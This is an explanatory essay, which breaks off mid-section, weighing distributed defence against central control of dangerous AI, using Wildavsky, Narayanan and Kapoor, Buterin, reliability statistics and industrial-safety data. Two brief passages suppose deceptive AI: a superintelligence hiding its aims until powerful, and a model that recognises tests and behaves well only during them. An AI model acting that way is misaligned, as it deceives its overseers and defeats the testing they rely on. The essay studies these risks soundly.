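# Learning from Frequent Small Failures Compared with Rare Untested Catastrophes in the Control of AI

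## What is the argument for preferring many small failures?

Some AI models can already find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and a common fear is that models will also help people make biological weapons. One broad way to guard against such capabilities is for a thousand organisations, such as hospitals, banks, water companies and town councils, to each defend their own networks with whatever staff and tools they have. The other is to hold the dangerous models in a single licensed facility, where guards, locks and background checks keep everyone else away from them.

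The thousand organisations will fail often. A nurse opens the wrong attachment, or a bank forgets to update an old server, and an intruder gets in. Afterwards somebody may work out how it happened, close the hole and warn others. The facility may run for decades without a break-in. That is a much better record, but nobody will have seen how the facility's security fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand organisations each suffer one serious intrusion every twenty years, and that each intrusion does one unit of harm. That comes to fifty intrusions and fifty units of harm a year. Suppose also that the facility fails once in a hundred years and that the failure does 5,000 units of harm, which also averages fifty units a year. The argument for preferring many small failures is that the organisations have fifty failures a year to learn from and the facility has almost none, so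 if learning from failure works, the organisations' average harm should fall below the facility's.

In distributed defence, many organisations each protect themselves against harmful uses or failures of AI, and no single body's failure exposes them all. Under a central control regime, one authority, or a very few, holds or licenses the dangerous capabilities and keeps them from everyone else. A failure mode is a particular way an arrangement can fail, such as a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an insider selling access. A bounded failure does limited harm and leaves people able to recover and correct the cause. A catastrophic failure does vastly more harm than ordinary failures, whether or not recovery is possible. A failure is irrecoverable if nobody can correct the cause afterwards and try again.

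### Trial and error

People had this argument about nuclear power and food additives long before they had it about AI. Much of it goes back to Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) defended his article "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", which he had published before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases.

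He answered that there is no learning without error. Under trial and error, people try a thing, see what goes wrong and correct it. Under what he called trial without error, nobody may try a thing until they can guarantee it will do no harm. That requires proving a negative by ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed this test. On his account, safety builds up over time, as pioneers suffer from the faults of the first models and later users benefit from the corrections. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from and more faults go uncorrected.

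Wildavsky also called the strategies behind these rules anticipation and resilience. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which predicts dangers and tries to prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear. A regulator that forbids the sale of a drug practises anticipation, while an industry able to create drugs for new diseases gives a society resilience.

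In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky pointed out that anticipation works only if the planner knows what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. They thought planners often could not know all this. Resilience needs far less foresight, but it requires a large stock of general-purpose resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, that people can use on problems they did not foresee.

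In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky associated resilience with decentralised, fast-moving trial and error, and anticipation with centralised, slow-moving regulation. Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) picked out the principle that matters most here, Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice". The stability of the whole depends on risk-taking by the parts, and if someone prevents the parts from facing risks, the whole loses its ability to adapt. Walter Olson put it more plainly in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*: large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown, some come to harm, and society learns about the hazards. When the parts are hospitals and banks, this is distributed defence. Wildavsky cautioned that dividing a risk helps only as long as the failure of one part is independent of the failure of its backups, a caveat Short thought critical.

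In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky granted that central prevention fails less often. He argued that guarding against every conceivable danger costs so much that small units cannot compete, which concentrates risk in large public and private organisations. Serious failures then become less likely, but any unexpected event that does happen is more likely to become a catastrophe, because everyone depends on the same response and the resources for recovery have already been spent on prevention.

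Wildavsky did not want to leave everything to resilience either. The letter describes the choice as a balance, in which a society covers the most likely or most dangerous evils in advance and deals with the rest as they come. In the book, too, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he wrote that resilience is the inferior strategy only where people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and can act on it. A decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had instead written that if things were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Wildavsky and Weiner added that the nightmares are potentially limitless, and that a society can exhaust itself preparing for them.

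These are separate grounds for central prevention, and they conflict in the case of an unprecedented AI disaster. Such a disaster might be too severe to recover from, which is a reason to prevent it, but it might also be too unfamiliar to predict, so it is doubtful that prevention would be aimed at the right thing. Wildavsky's concessions do not settle that case, and he said in the letter that the principles for striking the balance were "not so evident".

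### The dispute over AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, brought the word resilience into the AI dispute with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These policies include export controls on hardware, licence requirements for building or distributing models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

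They think governments could not enforce such policies for long, since the technical knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think the policies are brittle. If someone leaks a model's weights, a method for making models behave as intended stops working, or an adversary learns to train a comparable model, the barrier is gone, and meanwhile it has drawn attention away from other defences. Concentration adds another weakness, because when many applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows machines. And when only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

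The alternative is to put defences where attacks arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief. The mail filter, the browser, the operating system and a trained employee may each still stop the thief, whichever model he used, and defenders have spent decades improving these defences against human attackers.

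Their 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's emergent dangers justify extraordinary government intervention. They answer that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint". They grant that it was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and that requirement is hard to get around. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They argue that a government relying on nonproliferation alone will suffer more damage when "the dam eventually breaks".

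In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan come closer to arguing from learning. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, getting better at patching it, and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Anyone could use free automated tools to find flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders benefited more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this process was painful. They expect attackers with AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run by giving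 defenders time.

The argument makes two claims, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that relying on a single barrier makes failures large, because everyone behind it is exposed at once when it gives way. That could be true even if nobody learned anything from failures, and the invented numbers above already include it as the facility's 5,000 units. The second, illustrated by the story about worms, is that learning from failures reduces them over time. Only such a trend could bring the fifty intrusions a year down to forty or twenty.

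Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came to a similar preference because he feared concentrated power. His essay "My techno-optimism" responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In it, Buterin criticised plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). He proposed "d/acc" instead, which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders. The d stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. He returned to the idea in 2025 with "d/acc: one year later".

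In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Buterin, 2024), Buterin imagines that someone releases a plague that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects and that each carrier passes to eighteen others. He says that today it would reach every major city before anyone had begun to respond, but that the outbreak would be much smaller with routine wastewater monitoring, filtered indoor air and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly. People can install the filters without suffering the plague first, so this is anticipation in Wildavsky's terms, but no central authority has to run it. Buterin's case for decentralising therefore relies much less on learning than Wildavsky's does. He also sees a danger in central control, because many people would try to take over any institutions strong enough to stop the building of a very profitable technology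 and use them for their own ends.

### The case for central control

The strongest opposing argument focuses on the worst outcome and ignores the average. Suppose a model can help a small group release such a plague. If thousands of organisations hold the model, the plague can start with any one of them, however careful the rest are. If one facility holds it, inspectors have only one site to watch. Defences may also arrive long after the weapon, because hospitals adopt new technology through a slow process that, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note, attackers can skip.

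Short's objection about fairness also applies to AI. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who received which, and Short doubted that the prospect of "often nebulous benefits" would reassure people whose lives suffer from the errors of others. When intruders shut down a hospital, its patients are harmed without having agreed to it, even if the rest of society learns from the failure.

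The case for keeping AI in a few hands becomes much stronger if AI systems come to exceed human abilities across the board, a prospect usually called superintelligence. Such a system might behave well while it was weak and show its real aims only once it had enough power to prevail. There would then be no series of small failures to learn from beforehand, and perhaps no second attempt after the first large one. On this view, people must contain the capability itself, and limiting it to a few holders lets governments watch them.

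Narayanan and Kapoor reject that picture of AI. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and they regard deception by models as an engineering problem. But they acknowledge that their remedy suits only their own picture. Defence against a superintelligence, they write, would require "concentrating power and exercising central control over AI technology", and open-source AI, which they favour as a source of resilience, might release such a system. Early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers should help whatever AI turns out to be. Wide availability of powerful models and competition among regulators help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend those measures "cautiously", with readiness to change course. Part of the disagreement between advocates of resilience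 and advocates of nonproliferation is therefore about what kind of thing AI will become, which breaches at hospitals will not settle.

### The six premises

A preference for resilience is not yet an argument that learning makes distributed defence less harmful. That argument needs six premises.

1. Frequent failures give information that a spotless record cannot. Fifty intrusions a year show which doors intruders use. Decades without a break-in do not show which door would give way.
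2. Small failures share causes with large ones. If the old server behind a hospital's bad week has nothing in common with whatever would cause a catastrophe, then replacing it makes small failures rarer and leaves the large one as likely as before.
3. Those who suffer the failures correct the causes. Somebody has to find the hole, have the money and the motive to close it, and keep it closed.
4. Corrections spread before attackers profit. What one organisation has learned must reach the other 999 sooner than the intruder does.
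5. A central regime cannot get the same information by testing. If drills, simulations and hired burglars could teach the facility as much as real intrusions teach the thousand organisations, it would have the lessons without the harm.
6. No failure along the way is irrecoverable. Learning takes time, and people must still be in a position to learn after each failure.

If all six hold, distributed defence does less harm in the long run than a central control regime, even if it does as much harm, or more, at the start. With the invented numbers, both arrangements start out doing fifty units of harm a year. If the thousand organisations learn enough to cut their intrusions from fifty a year to forty, while the facility still fails once a century and does 5,000 units of harm, distributed defence then does ten units less harm a year. If the organisations had started at eighty intrusions a year,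 they would have to get below fifty to do less harm than the facility, and the extra harm they did in the meantime would count against them.

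## What can be inferred from many failures, and from none?

Decades without a break-in give some information about a facility's risk. If the facility had an even chance of failing each year, it would almost certainly fail within thirty years, so thirty years without a break-in rule out a risk that high. The argument from learning starts from the premise that fifty intrusions a year give information that such a record cannot. Doctors face the same problem when a new drug or operation has not yet harmed anyone, and they use a simple rule to calculate how much risk a clean record still allows.

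### A record without failures

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians set aside any value of p that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they keep is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

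Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients, because surgeons were reporting operations with no deaths or even no complications.

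If each year of the facility's life counts as one trial, thirty years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 3/30, or about 10 per cent a year. The bound is high for a place that has never failed because a facility with a 10 per cent annual risk would still have about a 4 per cent chance of going thirty years without a catastrophe. With a 2 per cent annual risk, it would have better than even odds of doing so.

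If a thousand similar, independent sites have also had no catastrophic failure in thirty years, their combined exposure, meaning the amount of operation in which a failure could have appeared, is 30,000 site-years. The bound falls to 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000 per site-year, a thousand times tighter than for one site.

An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on each site's yearly risk matters a great deal to a single hospital and its patients, but much less to someone who fears a plague that could start at any site. With a thousand such sites, the risk of a catastrophe somewhere is still up to about 10 per cent a year. For the world as a whole, thirty years without a catastrophe count as thirty trials, however many sites there were.

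The 30,000 site-years also give no extra information about a failure that involves all the sites at once, such as one caused by a flaw in software they all run, because that failure has had only thirty years in which to appear. At NASA, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Three separately written programs vote on every output, so the system fails only when at least two of them are wrong together. Each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but a common weakness could make them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, although each program would have failed alone about nine times. Testers who assumed independence would have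 plenty of small failures to study and would still underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

Engineers have good reason to expect such shared weaknesses. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who have never met make mistakes on the same ones. Hospitals that buy the same software and face the same intruders have even more in common than those versions did.

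### What the bound does not measure

The facility's 10 per cent bound depends on how long it has been observed, so comparing it with the sites' 1 in 10,000 does not show that the facility is more dangerous. A facility with only three years without a failure would have a bound of 63 per cent a year, however secure it was. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options by such bounds can make a decision-maker's judgements incoherent.

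The best estimate of a risk can be far below its upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from earlier work. A dye that radiologists inject causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new dye's risk, twelve times the risk of the old dye. Winkler and colleagues instead started from the belief that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, and updated it with the results from the 167 patients. They estimated the risk at 0.022 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.11 per cent.

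A drawback of this method is that the answer depends on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues tried several starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral, and the upper limit for the same 167 patients ranged from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. When a facility has no recorded failures, two reasonable experts can disagree widely about its failure rate, and the record will not show which of them is right. Fifty independent intrusions in a year leave much less room for disagreement, since they put the underlying rate between roughly 37 and 66 a year.

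Relying on the most pessimistic figure can also backfire. A screening programme tested about 13,000 newborns for rare disorders before one baby, the daughter of one of the three statisticians, tested positive. To estimate the chance that she was ill, they needed the test's false alarm rate, but there had been no false alarms before. Using the rule of three's cautious upper bound on that rate, the chance of illness was only 1.8 per cent, while using their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3 per cent. A government could make a similar mistake if it assumed the worst about the facility and therefore handed dangerous models to a thousand organisations, underestimating the risk of doing so.

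A record of zero failures may also mean that failures happened and nobody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The theft of a model's weights can go unnoticed because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so thirty years without a known theft is weaker evidence of safety than thirty years without an explosion.

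### How far a good run can take you

A facility's owners may want to know how much longer a good run is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. A clean run of length t₀ has probability e^(−Lt₀) if the failure rate is L, so the run makes high rates less believable in that proportion. Averaging over the rates gives the chance of getting through a further period t without failure:

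t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After thirty years without a failure, there is an even chance of another thirty without one, and about a 23 per cent chance of another hundred.

Extreme reliability is very hard to demonstrate. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is not excessive, since even at that rate a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10 per cent chance of suffering one. But an observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, about 114,000 years, before expecting a 50 per cent chance of another billion.

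Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure and that its owners want to trust for a million. The owners can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting that long only if they believed it had nearly an even chance before the test, so they have learned almost nothing from the test.

Neither a record of success nor a mathematical proof is enough to show that a system is extremely reliable. If builders have used the same method ten times and succeeded every time, an observer who started out ignorant should still allow about a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh attempt will fail, and more if the new product differs from the old ones. A mathematical proof covers a description of the system, which may leave out something in the real world. Combining these sources gives more confidence than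 any one of them alone, but still far too little. Even a team that achieved such reliability would not know it until the system had been used a great deal.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester must wait to see one failure. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the wait would be over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand copies tested at once. A thousand organisations have the same kind of advantage over one facility.

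Systems that need to act only rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system has to respond once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula brings the testing time down to about 1.3 years. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether it can recognise a wrong answer. They also complained of being quoted as having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had set none, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence that can be collected about it. The software that checks passes at the facility's gate could go through millions of trials, but an insider who turns to theft after ten years of good service is much harder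 to simulate.

### Failures that people correct

The thousand organisations also have failures, and they can remove the cause of each one. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on the failure rate that remains after a given exposure. They assumed that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, that removing one fault does not affect the others, and that people find and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.

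Take a fault that causes failures at rate L. The chance that it has caused none after exposure t, and so is still there, is e^(−Lt). It can do future harm only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

L × e^(−Lt).

A fault with a high L has probably shown itself already, so someone has removed it. A fault with a very low L is probably still there, but it seldom does anything. The worst fault lies in between. Differentiating with respect to L gives e^(−Lt) × (1 − Lt), which is zero when L = 1/t. Putting that value back in gives a contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No single fault can contribute more than this, so N faults together leave an expected failure rate of at most

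N / (et).

The thousand organisations build up 1,000 site-years of exposure in one year. By then, a fault that would cause a failure once in 100 site-years has almost certainly been removed. A fault that would cause one once in 100,000 site-years is almost certainly still present and contributes one failure per 100,000 site-years. A fault that would cause one once in 1,000 site-years contributes about 37 times as much on average, because it causes failures 100 times as often and has a 37 per cent chance of remaining undetected. If the organisations started with fifty shared faults and all applied every correction, the bound on their combined failures would be about 18 a year after one year and about 0.6 a year after thirty.

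After a long period of use, the remaining danger can come from faults too rare to have appeared. People who have corrected everything that went wrong have dealt with the common faults but know very little about those that appear once in that period.

The facility could also have fifty faults. After thirty years, its bound would then be about 0.6 failures a year, the same as for the thousand organisations combined, because each organisation's own bound is a thousand times lower. In the worst case, then, extra exposure does not reduce the total number of failures, but each failure affects one organisation among a thousand instead of the only facility.

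Most faults will not fail at exactly the worst rate, so real systems usually do better than this bound. The bound also depends on N, the number of faults. A thousand organisations, each with its own mix of old and new systems, probably have more faults between them than one simple, well-planned site. This favours the facility, and Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, showed how much the number of faults can matter. If a system has at most one dangerous fault, and only a 10 per cent chance of having even that, it has at least a 97.5 per cent chance of surviving another period as long as its test. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would give it 50 per cent. Such a belief about faults is hard to justify, and the bound no longer holds if more faults turn up than the builders expected.

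Data from software testing show the same slowdown that the theory predicts. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from tests of a military-style command and control system, in which engineers corrected the software as they went. Selected rows from their results are below, in the original time units.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time divided by mean time |
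|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The running time grew almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, while the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Large faults tend to appear and be removed first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them achieves less. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* suggests, from a mathematical model, that a developer might have to test for more than half of a system's useful life to find a third of its errors.

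In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failing on each input from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that reaching the reliability that aircraft need would have required removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also cite data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on some large software systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If the facility and the thousand organisations all have a fault of this kind, the facility has about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing it in thirty years. The organisations will see it about once every five years until they correct it, and it is almost certain to appear within thirty. An arrangement's observability advantage is the extra information it gets because its failures happen and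 people can study them, and here the organisations' advantage is very large.

However, the organisations get that information by suffering the failure. Losing one hospital's network may be acceptable if it warns 999 others. But if the failure releases a plague, the organisations' greater exposure has made a remote possibility nearly certain, and the facility was better off without the information. Exposure therefore protects people from a catastrophe only if the same causes produce a smaller failure first.

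### The chance that the next failure is new

The organisations can also use their list of incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a kind nobody has recorded. Suppose they have recorded 200 incidents, and 30 kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is 30/200, or 15 per cent. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

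The reasoning behind the estimate can be checked by leaving out one of the 200 incidents at a time. The omitted incident's kind would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if that kind occurred exactly once, which is true of 30 incidents. *STADS* (2018) uses the same estimate in software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species to predict how likely the next random input is to reveal a new one.

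The estimate helps a defender judge whether the list is nearly complete, but it applies only to the next incident. A related formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up in further observations, but *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it can become unstable once the further observations outnumber the original ones. After 200 incidents, a defender could reasonably forecast the next 200 but should not trust a forecast for the next 2,000.

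A bigger limitation is that the estimate ignores severity. A new wording for a fraudulent email and the first theft of a dangerous model each count as one new kind of failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a version that counts only the items an investigator finds interesting. If a defender counts only catastrophic kinds and no catastrophe has happened, the number of kinds seen exactly once is zero, so the estimate is also zero, which is plainly too low.

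The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If 200 incidents include no catastrophe, up to 1.5 per cent of incidents could be catastrophic, which at fifty incidents a year allows up to 0.75 catastrophes a year. But 200 incidents at that rate take four years, and applying the rule to four years without a catastrophe gives the same limit. Counting the small failures therefore adds nothing to the estimate of how often catastrophes happen. Small failures can improve that estimate only through what people learn about their causes.

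### The assumptions that AI strains

These methods came from medicine, codebreaking and software engineering, and they assume conditions that are hard to find in AI, such as a stable environment. Bishop and Bloomfield showed that when people start using a system in a new way, it has no exposure to that use, and the failure rate can jump back up. When they tested their bound on records from telephone exchanges, the exchanges did better than predicted early on and worse after long use. They attributed the later failures to new installations, whose settings or patterns of use probably triggered faults that had not mattered elsewhere.

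AI developers replace their models often, customers find new uses for them, and attackers deliberately change their methods. If the thousand organisations had to start again with fifty new faults every year, their bound would still be about 18 failures at the end of each year and would never fall to 0.6. That is too pessimistic as a general forecast, because a lesson about weak passwords still applies after the model changes. Bishop and Bloomfield also found that an upgrade matters little in the long run if the system stays in use long enough afterwards. The reliability growth defenders can expect therefore depends on how many of their faults are in the model and how many are in everything around it.

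Another assumption is that corrections work. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound rises in proportion to the number of failures people need before they find the cause, so needing three failures triples it. A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the system for a long time afterwards. They described evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. Developers often correct an AI model's behaviour by training it further, which changes some of the weights that also produce its other behaviour. This makes the side effects of a correction harder to identify than when a programmer edits a few lines of code.

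Finally, the statistics require that tests resemble use. Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain put its computerised protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in at most one emergency in a thousand. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, found that the upper bound on the failure rate rises if the mix of emergencies in use differs from the mix in the tests. To a close approximation, it is multiplied by the largest ratio between how often a kind of emergency occurs in use and how often it occurred in the tests.

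In their worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. One of the five kinds made up only six of the tests, or 0.2 per cent. If that kind makes up 10.2 per cent of real emergencies, the bound rises to about 1 in 25, although the system has never failed. Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers the bound to about 1 in 450, so a tester who knows which kinds to add needs relatively few extra tests.

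Success in tested situations sets no upper limit on how often a system fails in a kind of situation that nobody has tested. If a model could recognise tests and behaved well only during them, all of its real use would be of that untested kind.

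## Do small failures have the same causes as disasters?

The thousand organisations that suffer fifty intrusions a year will learn a good deal about how intruders get into hospitals and banks. But unless the intrusions and a plague have causes in common, the organisations won't learn from them how somebody might start a plague with an AI model. People who study accidents at work have disagreed about a similar question for most of a century. A factory has many cut fingers and very few deaths, so its managers would like to use the cut fingers to predict deaths.

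### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a book on preventing industrial accidents. From roughly 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 injure nobody. Safety managers still draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top and near misses, events that could have become serious failures but did not, at the bottom.

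*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two claims that grew out of Heinrich's work, that minor and severe accidents occur in a stable ratio and that they have similar causes. For example, if workers slip on the same oily floor 330 times, whether each one gets up unhurt, bruises a knee or breaks his skull depends on luck, and mopping up the oil would prevent all three outcomes.

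The argument from learning depends only on whether small failures and disasters have the same causes, not on whether they occur in a fixed ratio. A city might have 300 shoplifters for every murderer, year after year, but arresting the shoplifters would not reduce the number of murders.

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio now, because his original data are unavailable and his method was unclear. Later studies disagree about whether minor and severe events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes and another study that found distinct ones. They also cite Fred Manuele, a critic of Heinrich's triangle, who argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without lesser accidents as a warning.

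In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, recalls reaching the same view in the late 1980s. He and his colleagues noticed that the causes of worker deaths had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports. They had trouble making this case to senior management because many people in the industry believed, based on the triangle, that driving minor injuries almost to zero would somehow eliminate deaths too.

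### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, the vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Federal investigators blamed failings throughout the company (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*).

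At the investigators' urging, BP also paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries to workers, from process safety, which means keeping flammable and poisonous materials inside the tanks and pipes. BP's personal injury rates had improved significantly before the explosion. In a passage that Izundu quoted in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

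Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, but they do not stop a tower from overflowing. The injury rate therefore did not measure the danger of an explosion, and it gave managers false reassurance.

The refinery did have small failures to learn from. The same vent stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade without an explosion. Each release would have needed only a larger cloud, a spark and people nearby to cause a similar disaster. If managers had counted and investigated those releases as carefully as they counted injuries, they would have had a much better warning.

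### What the mines show

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They checked whether the number of lesser incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives the factor by which one additional incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year. The right-hand column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of incident.

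| One additional incident of this kind | Odds of a death, multiplied by | After allowing for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Injury needing treatment but no lost or restricted days | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

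Mine size explains most of the pattern in the middle column, so the column is weaker evidence for the triangle than it looks. A mine with two thousand workers has more sprained ankles and more deaths than an equally careful mine with twenty. After Yorio and Moore allowed for size, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries still did.

Events with no injury still predicted deaths, even though they did the least harm. Mines have to report such events only if they are of certain dangerous kinds, such as fires, explosions, hoist failures and roof falls. About three-quarters of the 22,140 events in the study were falls of the roof or the rock face. A roof fall that injures nobody could easily have killed a miner standing underneath. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events had more causes in common with deaths than ordinary injuries did. This is plausible, but the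 gap between 1.02 and 1.01 is too small to prove it.

When Yorio and Moore sorted mines by working days lost to injury, the triangle reappeared. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had about 17 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds were 2.7 times as high, and mines that lost between 1 and 16 days were no more likely to have a death than mines that lost none. However, Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying many others, so the exact boundaries deserve little trust. They concluded that reducing lesser incidents should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later study of American mines, also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths the following year, with significant caveats.

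Small failures can predict disasters without having the same causes. A careless manager might neglect both the handrails and the roof supports, so that falls on the stairs would predict roof falls even though fixing the handrails would not prevent them. Yorio and Moore did not examine whether the causes were the same. If AI resembles mining in this respect, an inspector could reasonably look first at the organisations with the most intrusions, since they are probably careless about other things too. But those organisations could not assume that fixing the weaknesses that allowed the intrusions had made a catastrophe less likely.

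### Counting the steps to a meltdown

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead looks for events that would have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if more things had gone wrong, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An independent committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island the following year made the need for it obvious.

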